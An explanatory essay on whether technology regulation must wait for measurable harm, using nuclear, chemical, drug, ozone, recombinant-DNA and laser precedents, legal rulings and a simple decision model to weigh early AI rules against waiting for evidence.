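# Must harm come first? Measurable harm as a condition for regulating technology, the nuclear precedent, and its limits for AI

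## From building a technology to regulating it: the terms of the question

Governments can restrict a technology before anyone has used it, after it has hurt people, or somewhere in between. Many people think technologies nearly always follow a build-test-regulate sequence: inventors build the thing, people try it out, and lawmakers act once it has caused measurable harm. Measurable harm is damage that people can detect, count and link to a cause well enough to justify a rule. The usual example is nuclear weapons, and people have recently extended the comparison to artificial intelligence (AI).

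On 6 July 2026, Yvette Cooper, then the UK's foreign secretary, compared AI with nuclear technology. Cooper (2026), *Britain’s place in the new world order*, an essay for the London policy institute Chatham House, also covered war, energy prices and economic coercion. She wrote that Britain had helped to build a consensus on nuclear safety after the Second World War, and that the great powers have no such agreements on AI. Bernama's *Uk's Cooper*, a news-agency report, quoted her as saying that nuclear agreement "came only after the world saw the terrifying power of the new technology". She went on: "We cannot afford to wait for an AI equivalent of Hiroshima."

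Others wanted much the same. On the day her essay appeared, Chesterman and Hall (2026) called for an international AI agency in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. Five months later, with the guardrails still missing, Krasodomski (2026) urged Britain in *How the UK should push for safer AI* to use its presidency of the G20, the forum of large economies, to secure them, and warned that it would need the support of the US and China.

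Cooper's argument runs together three questions that have separate answers.

Do rules in fact wait for harm? Cooper says that nuclear rules did. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, make the general case, also for Chatham House. Their examples include the Chernobyl reactor disaster of 1986, which led to international norms on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. But their claim is weaker than Cooper's. They hold that lasting international regimes "rarely emerge through foresight alone", which leaves room for some that did and for many in which foresight helped. They also warn that crises often produce rules of some kind without reliably producing good ones. The historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026), in *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, finds even this too hopeful. He puts the chance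 of some AI disaster above 90% and fears that the competition between companies, and between the US and China, would carry on regardless. If he is right, harm isn't enough to produce a rule, whether or not it is necessary. (Hiroshima itself may be a poor example, since the US proposed UN control of nuclear resources in 1946 and, as CISAC's *The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now* points out, stability took decades.)

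History can't settle whether rules should wait for harm, because that is a question about what to do. Cooper holds that nuclear rules came late and concludes that AI rules must come early. Someone could accept her history and still conclude that late rules are better, because the people who wrote them understood what they were regulating.

Cooper's phrase "AI equivalent of Hiroshima" implies harm that happens in one place on one morning, with a cause nobody could dispute. AI might do damage like that, but it might also do small amounts of damage to very many people, or damage that nobody can undo by the time they notice it. In those cases, a government that waits for a Hiroshima before regulating would never get a clear signal, or would get one too late for it to be useful.

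### The steps from harm to rule

A lot has to happen between someone getting hurt and a working rule, as a simple product can illustrate. Suppose a dairy sends out a batch of soft cheese containing *Listeria*, a bacterium that can kill frail people. *Exposure* happens when customers eat the cheese, and in this example forty thousand do.

*Detection* comes when somebody notices more illness than usual. Suppose doctors in the region normally report five cases of listeriosis a month, and this month they report twenty. Twenty is recognizable as an increase only because someone recorded cases before the outbreak.

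The next step is *attribution*, which means showing that a particular technology, product or actor caused a particular harm. Investigators ask the twenty patients, and twenty healthy neighbours, what they have eaten. Sixteen of the patients ate the cheese, compared with four of the neighbours. So the odds of having eaten it are 4 to 1 among the patients and 1 to 4 among the neighbours, an odds ratio of 16. This is strong evidence, but people who buy that cheese may also tend to buy the same ham, and the ham could be the source. A laboratory therefore compares the DNA of bacteria from the patients with that of bacteria from an unopened packet of the cheese, and a close match removes most of the remaining doubt.

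Officials then *weigh* the damage against the downsides of acting. This is easy for cheese, since a recall costs one dairy some money and shoppers can buy a different cheese. If the same bacterium had turned up in a scarce medicine, twenty cases might have led only to a warning on the label.

None of this leads to a law without a *political trigger*, something that makes a minister take up cheese safety, such as a death on the evening news, a lawsuit, or pressure from rival dairies that want their customers back. The *rule* comes only after that, perhaps that every dairy must heat-treat its milk or test each batch. The next step is *verification*, or checking that people obey the rule, which inspectors do by taking samples from factories and shops. Verification is much harder in arms control (agreements between states that limit the testing, number, type, spread or use of weapons), where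 each party needs to check that the others are keeping their word, because inspectors cannot enter a country that refuses to let them in.

The chain can break at any link. If the cheese contained a trace of a chemical instead of *Listeria*, it might raise the lifetime risk of a common cancer from 10% to 10.1%. If a million people ate it, a thousand more of them would get cancer, on top of the hundred thousand who would have got it anyway. The listeriosis outbreak was tiny by comparison. But the extra cancers would appear over decades and look exactly like the others, so no patient could tell whether hers was one of the thousand. This is diffuse harm, which is spread so thinly that the total may be large while no single case stands out. Here the chain would probably break at detection, so nobody would weigh the harm.

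### Rules before harm and rules after it

An ex ante rule applies before any harm. A licence is one, and so is a required safety test. An ex post rule applies afterwards, and the main example is liability, the duty to pay damages to people one has injured. (Liability does some of its work in advance, since a dairy that expects to pay for poisoning its customers will clean its vats.)

A rule can apply before harm occurs even if lawmakers adopted it after earlier harm. A law requiring milk to be heat-treated is an ex ante rule, because it protects people from each new batch before anyone drinks it. But Parliament may have passed it only after a hundred people had died. Cooper's complaint is about when lawmakers adopt rules. So licensing reactors or testing medicines in advance does not by itself show that a country adopted these requirements before harm occurred.

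Steven Shavell's classic paper, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the regulator or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm it did, whether its victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. A dairy that knows its own equipment better than any inspector is a good candidate for liability, because it can pick the cheapest effective precaution. But a small dairy that kills fifty people will go bankrupt before it has paid full damages, so damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it. And people who never learn what made them ill don't sue. Diffuse harm, which makes a new rule hard to justify, therefore also weakens the liability that is supposed to hold in the meantime.

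In the working-paper version, Shavell (1983) concluded that activities with significant hazards to health or the environment ought to face direct constraints. Shavell (1984), *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, argues that combining liability and regulation is usually better still because they fail for different reasons: regulators know too little, while private parties may escape a lawsuit or lack the money to pay. For AI, these considerations conflict sharply. Private companies control most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail, as Wilkinson and colleagues observe, and this favours liability. But the crises they worry about include frozen financial markets and engineered pathogens, and no company could pay for the damage.

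The best-known argument for acting early is the precautionary principle. Its standard wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states are not to use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to delay cost-effective steps to protect the environment.

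Principle 15 is more modest than people on either side tend to assume. States that follow it can't use uncertainty as a reason for delay, but they can still use others, such as expense. The damage has to be serious or irreversible, the measures have to be cost-effective, and states apply the principle only "according to their capabilities". It concerns the environment, so applying it to AI requires an argument by analogy. Most importantly, it sets no standard for how much evidence makes something a threat. Almost everyone agrees that regulators need less than full certainty but more than a bare possibility, and Principle 15 is little help to people who disagree about how much evidence between those two points is enough.

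### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting and acting early both have drawbacks. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of this dilemma in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that a technology is easy to change early on, but people don't yet know enough about its harmful effects to justify changing it. Later they do know, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", in the passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Researchers now call a version of this for AI the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on AI risks before the evidence is firm and waiting until it may be too late.

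The law article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology's effects are hard to foresee early and why the technology is hard to change later. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects don't exist yet because they depend on large numbers of people adopting it and rearranging their lives around it. By the time they have done so, companies, workers and customers have an interest in keeping things as they are. From the start, the benefits of an innovation also tend to be concrete and immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and diffuse and to fall on everybody.

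Societies do control some technologies, so the dilemma can't be as strict as it sounds. The same article reviews some forty years of experience and finds that control often catches up. Governments started cleaning up cars, for example, after drivers had put millions of dirty ones on the road. This was easier because the pollutants were familiar even when the engines were new, so regulators could predict the damage without waiting for it.

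Civilian nuclear power is a more awkward case for Collingridge, who thought it was the strongest example of his dilemma. By the article's figures, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania exposed the public to so little radiation that no deaths are projected. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people at or soon after the accident, and about 4,000 more may die early from cancer. That is terrible, but far short of the catastrophe many people expected from the industry. The article attributes this to layers of backup equipment and to the danger being concentrated in a small number of plants with competent operators.

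This is not very reassuring about AI, for two reasons. First, the article states explicitly that catching up counts as success only if the damage in the meantime is gradual and reversible. Second, it lists three kinds of risk that societies have managed badly: those that work through newly discovered mechanisms, those that depend heavily on how people and politics respond, and those that come from diffuse, loosely defined capabilities. General-purpose AI appears to pose all three.

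Collingridge proposed several remedies for the dilemma. The best known is to prefer technologies that are *corrigible*, meaning that people can still correct their mistakes with them after the fact. Genus and Stirling describe others, such as keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment, which people who cite the dilemma tend to undervalue. These remedies focus less on predicting harm than on being able to back out.

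### The two technologies

A nuclear weapon gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus can break into two lighter ones, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which go on to split other nuclei. If enough of the material is packed closely enough together, the splitting multiplies through dozens of generations in about a millionth of a second. The energy released is the weapon's yield, measured as the weight of TNT, a chemical explosive, that would release the same amount. A kiloton is a thousand tons of TNT, and a megaton is a million. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, from the fission of less than a kilogram of uranium.

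The fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive. They rise with the fireball, mix with any dust and soil it has sucked up, and settle to the ground as fallout, some nearby within hours and some months later on the other side of the world. So the same explosion does both obvious harm and thinly scattered harm, like that from the chemical in the cheese.

An AI model of the sort that worries Cooper is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers start with random weights, have the model predict pieces of text or other data, measure how wrong it was, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error, repeating the process many times. The finished model may be able to write software or carry out long tasks on a computer by itself. Developers can't tell what it can do just by looking at the weights,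 so they have to test it. A capability evaluation is an organised test of what a model can do, including dangerous things, before or after release. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models.

A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers and sells access can watch how customers use it, refuse some requests, or withdraw the model altogether. It can also decide not to offer the model at all. The AI company Anthropic once held back a powerful model for fear that it would help people find security holes in software, according to The Next Web's *UK’s Cooper warns of an AI ‘Hiroshima’ and calls for global rules*. Anthropic imposed this restriction before any harm had occurred, though no law required it.

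The alternative is open release, in which the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Much of the appeal is that outsiders can then study the model, adapt it and run it on their own machines without asking permission. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copies back. The dairy could recall its cheese, and any packets it missed would have rotted within weeks, but copies of the weights can be kept indefinitely. For an openly released model, the period in which Collingridge thought control was easy may therefore end on the day of release.

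## How much proof of harm to demand, and what waiting costs

Principle 15 leaves open how much evidence makes something a threat, but judges who review safety rules have to decide. The best-known attempts are two American rulings, from 1976 and 1980. Both concern chemicals that everyone agreed were poisonous at high doses. In each case, a government agency wanted to restrict much lower doses before anyone had proved that those were hurting people. The government won the first case and lost the second.

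### Leaded petrol and benzene

Refiners had been adding lead to petrol since 1923 because it let engines run more efficiently. By the 1970s about 90% of American petrol contained lead, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger" public health, and in 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead over five years to an average of 0.5 grams per gallon. Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, and several other companies sued, arguing that the EPA needed proof of actual harm, and of harm from petrol alone. Three judges of the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, threw the rule out by two votes to one. The full court then reheard the case and, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), upheld the rule by five to four.

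Judge Skelly Wright wrote for the majority that endangering people is different from injuring them, since a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it. So the EPA had to show only a "significant risk of harm". He also rejected Ethyl's fallback argument that the harm must be probable. He held that danger depends on both probability and severity, so a small chance of a great harm can justify a rule, just as a large chance of a small harm can. The EPA could also consider lead from petrol together with lead from other sources. If food put 30 micrograms into every 100 grams of someone's blood and the air put in another 30, neither amount would be dangerous alone, but the total of 60 would be.

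Wright thought certainty would probably come too late to be useful. Low doses of lead might do their damage over a lifetime, and Americans had breathed it at then-current levels for only 15 to 20 years. Everybody breathed it, so scientists had no unexposed group for comparison. People also got lead from food, water and old paint, which made it hard to isolate the effect of cars. Nobody could ethically speed up the research by giving people more lead.

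The dissenters thought this demanded far too little of the EPA. Judge Malcolm Wilkey quoted the EPA's admission, in an internal memo, that none of the studies it cited on contaminated dust directly implicated car exhaust in harming anyone. The EPA's theory was that small children swallowed this dust, and Wilkey objected that the most contaminated dust was in busy roads, where toddlers don't play. He was right that the EPA hadn't proved its theory, which the EPA itself called a hypothesis. The majority answered that the law didn't require proof, although it did require more than "hunches or wild guesses".

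The second case, *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1980), concerned benzene, which is found in petrol and solvents and can cause leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million (ppm) to 1 ppm. Its evidence came almost entirely from much higher doses. Turkish shoemakers who developed leukaemia had worked in 150 to 650 ppm. At two Ohio plants, seven of 748 workers had died of leukaemia, compared with an expected 1.4, but the air at one plant had sometimes reached 1,000 ppm. Only one study pointed to extra leukaemia below 10 ppm. It found three deaths among 594 workers, compared with an expected 0.2, and those three workers had probably handled other carcinogens too. OSHA said it couldn't calculate how dangerous 10 ppm was. Its policy was to assume that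 no dose of a carcinogen was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage.

Five of the nine justices voted to strike down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, held that OSHA first had to show it was "at least more likely than not" that the old limit left workers facing a "significant risk". OSHA had to show that the risk was probably big enough to matter, not that a worker would probably get leukaemia, so even a small risk could qualify.

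Stevens wrote that if a drink of chlorinated water had a one in a billion chance of giving someone fatal cancer, the risk clearly wouldn't be significant. If regularly breathing petrol vapour with 2% benzene in it had a one in a thousand chance of killing someone, a reasonable person might well call that significant. He left everything between those two risks, which differ by a factor of a million, to OSHA's judgement. An industry estimate in the case sounds tiny but falls near the top of that range. It was that existing exposures would kill at most two of about 30,000 workers every six years, which over a 45-year career comes to at most 15 deaths, or one worker in 2,000.

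Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, objected that the evidence Stevens wanted might not exist for a long time. Leukaemia can take from two to more than twenty years to appear, and employers had only recently had to keep benzene down to 10 ppm. Meanwhile, workers would bear the uncertainty. Stevens replied that OSHA needn't wait for deaths, since it could use animal experiments or extrapolate from high doses, as long as it made a finding. In 1986 the D.C. Circuit, in *In re United Steelworkers of America*, called it undisputed that benzene posed significant health risks, and in 1987 OSHA adopted the 1 ppm limit again. Workers had waited nine years for it, partly because OSHA itself was slow.

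The two rulings are closer than their outcomes suggest, since both allowed for rules before anyone had proved an injury and both used the phrase "significant risk". The EPA had weighed its evidence and judged the risk significant, whereas OSHA, as Stevens saw it, had relied on a presumption. The statutes also differed. Even within the Clean Air Act, Congress required more proof for a more disruptive kind of rule. As Wright pointed out, the Act required an actual "adverse effect" on health or welfare before the EPA could start setting national air-quality standards, which oblige every state to act.

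### Who has to prove it

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is missing. OSHA had tried to put the burden on industry, but Stevens put it back on OSHA because whoever proposes a rule normally has to justify it. The EPA's burden in Ethyl was lighter, because the judges required it to have a rational basis for calling the danger significant but not to show that harm was probable.

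Under American law, which Congress tightened after drug disasters, a company must prove to regulators that a new drug is safe and works before selling it. Without studies, the drug stays off the market, whereas workers exposed to benzene at 5 ppm go on breathing it if nobody studies the risk. A drug company therefore has a strong reason to pay for research, while a company that uses benzene has some reason to prefer that the research not be done.

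This reversal suits drugs because the manufacturer knows the product best, no industry depends on it yet, and researchers can give it to some volunteers and not to others, which they could never do with lead in the air. The ability to run such trials matters most, because requiring a manufacturer to prove safety is close to a ban when no feasible study could settle the question.

For chemicals like these, all four of Shavell's considerations favour regulation over liability. A government institute is better placed than a refiner to run the large studies of workers needed to find out what low doses of benzene do to blood. A small workshop that uses solvents probably couldn't pay full damages. Few victims would sue, because the disease appears years later and lead from exhaust can't be told apart from lead in food once it is in the blood. Administrative costs often favour liability, since courts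 get involved only after somebody has been hurt, but here one rule for all refiners is cheaper than thousands of trials with expert witnesses. Shavell thought the law's choices between regulation and liability broadly follow his criteria.

Lawsuits also have a burden of proof, which weakens liability further. Courts traditionally award damages only if the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. At the Ohio plants, seven workers died of leukaemia where researchers expected 1.4 deaths. Roughly 80% of the deaths were therefore due to something about the work, and each family would have had a good case. If the exposure had raised the risk by 10% instead of fivefold, only one death in eleven would have been due to it. Every family would then lose, and the company would pay nothing for the deaths it caused.

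### What waiting is worth

A regulator that demands more proof is usually choosing to wait for it, and economists have a theory of when waiting is worthwhile. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) analyzed the choice of whether to develop wilderness that could not be restored afterward, when people would learn more about its value over time.

Suppose that a dam would be worth 50, and that the valley it would flood will turn out to be worth either nothing or 80, with equal chances. Building now yields 50 minus an expected loss of 40, which is 10, so a planner who looked only at this average would build. But if she waits until she knows what the valley is worth, she will build only if it is worth nothing, which gives her an even chance of 50, or 25 on average. Waiting is worth 15 more than building now, so she should build now only if delay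 would lose her more than 15. Economists call this extra amount the quasi-option value. It exists even for a planner who is not averse to risk and only wants to maximise the average.

The argument favours postponing whichever step nobody can undo, which is often introducing the technology rather than adopting the rule. This can mean regulating before governments know more. If a company is about to publish a model's weights, for example, a government that waits for more evidence allows a release that nobody can reverse.

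Rules can be hard to undo as well. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, notes in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis that money spent on equipment with only one use is lost if the policy turns out to be a mistake. A factory that had installed special ventilation to cut benzene to 1 ppm couldn't recover the cost if 10 ppm turned out to be harmless.

The argument also depends on new information arriving. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, notes that Arrow and Fisher assumed it would arrive whether or not development went ahead. This is plausible for a valley, which botanists can study without flooding it, but less so for a technology whose effects appear only when many people use it, the case that worried Collingridge. There, a small, reversible trial may be worth more than either waiting or full release.

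### A worked example

A simple model shows how these considerations interact. Let *p* be the chance that a technology is dangerous, and *H* the loss if it is and nobody stops it. A government can adopt a rule early, which averts a share *e* of *H* but causes a loss *C* if the technology is harmless. Or it can wait, with a chance *q* that a warning comes in time for a later rule to avert all of *H*.

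The expected loss from acting early is *p*(1 − *e*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*C*, and the expected loss from waiting is *p*(1 − *q*)*H*. Subtracting one from the other, acting early is better when

*pH*(*e* − *q*) > (1 − *p*)*C*.

If *p* = 5%, *H* = 1,000 and *C* = 20, then *pH* is 50 and (1 − *p*)*C* is 19, so *e* has to exceed *q* by more than 0.38. An early rule that averts the whole loss is worth having if the chance of a timely warning is below 0.62. One that averts 40% of it is worth having only if that chance is below 0.02.

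Solving for *p* gives the amount of proof to demand. When *e* is greater than *q*, the government should act once *p* exceeds *C* / (*C* + *H*(*e* − *q*)). With a fully effective early rule and an even chance of a timely warning, this threshold is 3.8%. If the loss were ten times as large, the threshold would fall to 0.4%, which is Wright's point about small chances of great harms. "More likely than not" is the right threshold only if the extra loss an early rule would avert roughly equals the rule's cost if it proved unnecessary.

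But a larger catastrophe doesn't always make it better to act early. If *q* is greater than *e*, waiting is better no matter how large *H* is, because a weak rule now is worse than a good chance of a complete one later.

That result depends on strong simplifying assumptions: the later rule works perfectly, there are no false alarms, and the government never strengthens its early rule, even after a warning. The model also leaves out what either rule costs if the danger is real. If the government can make a partial early rule complete after a warning, acting early is better when *pHe*(1 − *q*) > (1 − *p*)*C*. The table gives the chance of a timely warning below which the early rule is better, for the original cost and for half that cost.

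| Early rule | *C* = 20 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Averts the whole loss | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Averts 40%, never strengthened | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Averts 40%, strengthened after a warning | 0.05 | 0.525 |

A light, partial rule can be a good idea even if there is a 50% chance of a timely warning, provided the government is willing to build on the rule.

The model also treats *q* as fixed, although some early rules exist mainly to raise it. In the Benzene case, Stevens suggested that OSHA could set a limit of 5 ppm and still require employers to monitor the air and test workers' blood at lower exposures, which would show whether the limit was too high. When OSHA considered cottonseed processing mills in the 1980s, it found "not sufficient evidence of significant risk" that it could substantially reduce with lower dust limits, according to a U.S. Department of Justice court brief. But medical experts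 had unanimously recommended health checks for the workers, partly to collect that evidence.

### Acting on risks that nobody can calculate

All this assumes that somebody can estimate *p*, and for the worst AI risks nobody can do so with any precision. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who write the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, have argued that estimates of AI extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson (2024) disagrees in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*. He points out that governments already act on rough estimates about pandemics and climate change, and that experts' guesses about AI aren't arbitrary. Experts can break the question into parts: whether anyone will build AI more capable than people, whether its goals will conflict with human ones, and whether that would be fatal. Each part has some precedent (for example, humans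 have wiped out many less capable species), and multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate.

This shows that people can make an estimate, but the estimate may be too vague to use. If the three probabilities are 50% to 90%, 10% to 50%, and 5% to 50%, their product could be anything from 0.25% to 22.5%. The 3.8% threshold from the example falls well inside that range.

Tokson's other argument relies less on the number. He recommends *maximin*, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of waiting is a loss of 1,000, and the worst outcome under a rule that averts 40% is a loss of 600, so maximin favours the rule. But it would still favour the rule if *p* were one in a billion, or if *C* were 500. Tokson avoids the first problem by applying maximin only to "nontrivial" risks, which makes the argument depend on probability again. On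 the second, he accepts that regulation might be unjustified if the benefits it impedes are likely to outweigh the harms.

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, more moderately proposes keeping cost-benefit analysis but giving worst-case outcomes more weight. He argues that conventional risk analysis encourages officials to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. AI companies won't make up for this, because they don't pay for diffuse harm and are under pressure to outpace competitors. In the example, counting *H* double would make the 40% rule the better choice whenever *q* is below 0.21, instead of 0.02. That is a big change, and it isn't obvious why the weight should be two rather than ten. Kolt also wants governments to try several unrelated kinds of rule at once, which is sensible when nobody knows how well any of them will work.

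The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the best-known critic of precautionary reasoning, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle, in its strong form, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because precautions carry risks of their own. A regulator that demands three more years of tests may keep a dangerous drug off the market, but it may also keep a good one from patients who die waiting. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to be a clear guide only because people notice some of these dangers and overlook others.

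For AI, *C* could include deaths caused by a rule delaying a medical discovery, as well as money. If *C* were more than about 53 in the example, the early rule would be a mistake even if it worked perfectly and no warning ever came.

Sunstein defends a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophes. When nobody can assign probabilities and the worst case is terrible, he thinks guarding against it can make sense if doing so isn't too expensive and doesn't create comparable dangers. Tokson could accept nearly all of that. They might still disagree about how much a particular rule would cost. A month of compulsory tests before a model's release would cost far less than a ban on building the model.

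## Whether earlier technologies were regulated before or after harm

Drug law is the best-known evidence that regulation follows harm. The United States passed its two main drug statutes in 1938 and 1962, each within about a year of a disaster. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) notes that scholars now treat this as the usual account of how regulation starts, in which a disaster angers the public and politicians respond. Both statutes fit this account, though less neatly than their dates suggest.

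### Two drug laws

Doctors had safely used sulfanilamide, an early treatment for bacterial infections, as a tablet and a powder. In 1937 a Tennessee company wanted a liquid version, and its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. According to *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981), the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity. It began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide in early September. On 11 October the American Medical Association heard of deaths in Tulsa, and its laboratory soon identified the poison. More than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

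Harm is seldom as easy to measure as it was in this case. The victims had the same unusual kidney failure, and they had all taken one product. Inspectors traced the bottles through sales records and recovered more than 97% of the 240 gallons. But selling an untested poison was legal, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that they contained alcohol.

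Congress passed the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following June. According to the FDA, which had wanted the bill all along, it had been stalled in Congress for five years. The deaths prompted Congress to pass it and to add a section requiring manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer who handled the application, kept refusing it because the drug had been inadequately tested. That December, a doctor's letter in a British journal suggested that thalidomide damaged nerves. In November 1961 a German paediatrician linked the drug to babies born with missing or shortened limbs, and its German maker withdrew it. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts the worldwide toll at more than 10,000 children in 46 countries.

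Very few of thalidomide's victims were American, though the 1938 law let companies give doctors unapproved drugs for "investigational" use with almost no supervision. About 20,000 Americans took thalidomide this way. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* counts ten deformed babies whose mothers got the drug from American sources. The Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* gives 12 victims, and Discover's estimate of 17 includes those whose mothers got it abroad. The FDA was slow to learn how far the drug had spread. Kelsey told an interviewer in 1962 that around 15,000 Americans had taken it and that she knew of no affected babies. Ten days later, the FDA raised the number of patients to nearly 20,000, according to Scientific American's *Sixty Years Later, and Thalidomide Is Still With Us*.

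The harm from thalidomide that moved Congress in 1962 had happened almost entirely in other countries. It also saved a failing bill that originally had other aims. Its sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, had been holding hearings for more than two years, at first on drug prices and marketing. In July his own subcommittee leaked Kelsey's story to the *Washington Post*, according to an Asterisk review of *Reputation and Power*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA. By October the bill was law. It tightened the rules for testing drugs on people, which was a sensible response to thalidomide. It also required companies to prove that drugs worked, though nobody doubted that thalidomide was an effective sedative.

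Carpenter argues that the FDA and its allies in Congress drove both reforms and used the disasters to pass them. That seems right about the timing, but it is less convincing as an argument that the disasters didn't matter, since the allies had failed to pass either bill without a disaster.

### Ozone, DNA and lasers

Manufacturers once used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans and refrigerators, partly because these gases react with almost nothing. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that this stability was dangerous because CFCs would drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom removes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, loses it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with more ozone. One chlorine atom could destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way, and a thinner ozone layer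 would let through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences endorsed the basic theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer, and in March 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans. This ban came seven years before anyone had measured a loss of ozone.

Getting other countries to act on other uses took much longer, and for a while the case for action weakened. The Academy's estimate of the eventual ozone loss fell from about 16% in 1979 to between 2% and 4% in 1984. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna committing them to research and cooperation but not to cuts. Two months later British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than 30%, which no model had predicted. In September 1987, 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve their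 use of CFCs by the end of the century. Research aircraft were still flying over Antarctica that month to find out what had caused the hole, and scientists announced strong evidence that chlorine was the cause two weeks after the signing.

The Montreal Protocol came after scientists had detected the ozone hole but before they had firmly attributed it to CFCs, and nobody could identify a person whom the ozone loss had injured. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later maintained that the hole hadn't driven the talks, because its cause was still unknown, but it must have helped to keep ministers interested. In 1990, with the cause settled, governments agreed to phase out CFCs altogether, so the protocol was a partial early rule that they strengthened after a warning.

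Molecular biologists restricted their own experiments before any harm had been demonstrated. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which caused tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. A colleague objected that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others publicly asked scientists to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. About 150 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out how to resume the experiments safely, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

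The guidelines matched precautions to the suspected danger. Ordinary laboratory practice was enough for the mildest experiments, while riskier ones needed sealed rooms or weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory, and a few were forbidden. The NIH began loosening the rules within three years, as tests and experience suggested that the danger was smaller than people had feared. No one had traced an illness to such an experiment. (The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, so companies could ignore them, though most said they would comply.)

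Laser weapons designed to blind soldiers are the clearest case of a ban before use. Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military experts. By October 1995, American and Chinese companies were developing such weapons, but there had been no confirmed use of them to blind troops in battle. That month, governments adopted a protocol banning lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. Negotiators could predict the harm because doctors had seen what lasers did to eyes in laboratory accidents. The protocol is narrow, and armies may still use lasers to aim weapons, even if these sometimes blind people.

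All these early rules were easier to adopt because they required fairly little sacrifice. Spray cans had good substitutes, biologists lost a year or two on some experiments, and armies gave up a weapon they had barely begun to buy. Refrigerators were harder to do without, which may be why more than nine years passed between the first country's rules on CFCs in spray cans and a treaty.

### Three Mile Island

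The accident at Three Mile Island on 28 March 1979 hurt almost nobody but greatly changed the American nuclear industry. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the roughly 2 million people around Three Mile Island received an average dose of about 1 millirem from the accident. A chest X-ray gives about 6, and natural radiation in the area gives 100 to 125 a year. The collective dose was therefore about 2,000 person-rem, which would cause about one fatal cancer on the cautious assumption that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Around 400,000 of those people would die of cancer anyway, so no study could detect the difference.

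The NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident* says the accident had "the greatest impact on nuclear regulation of any single event in history". Over the next few years, the NRC rewrote its requirements for emergency planning, operator training and control room design, and supervised plants more closely.

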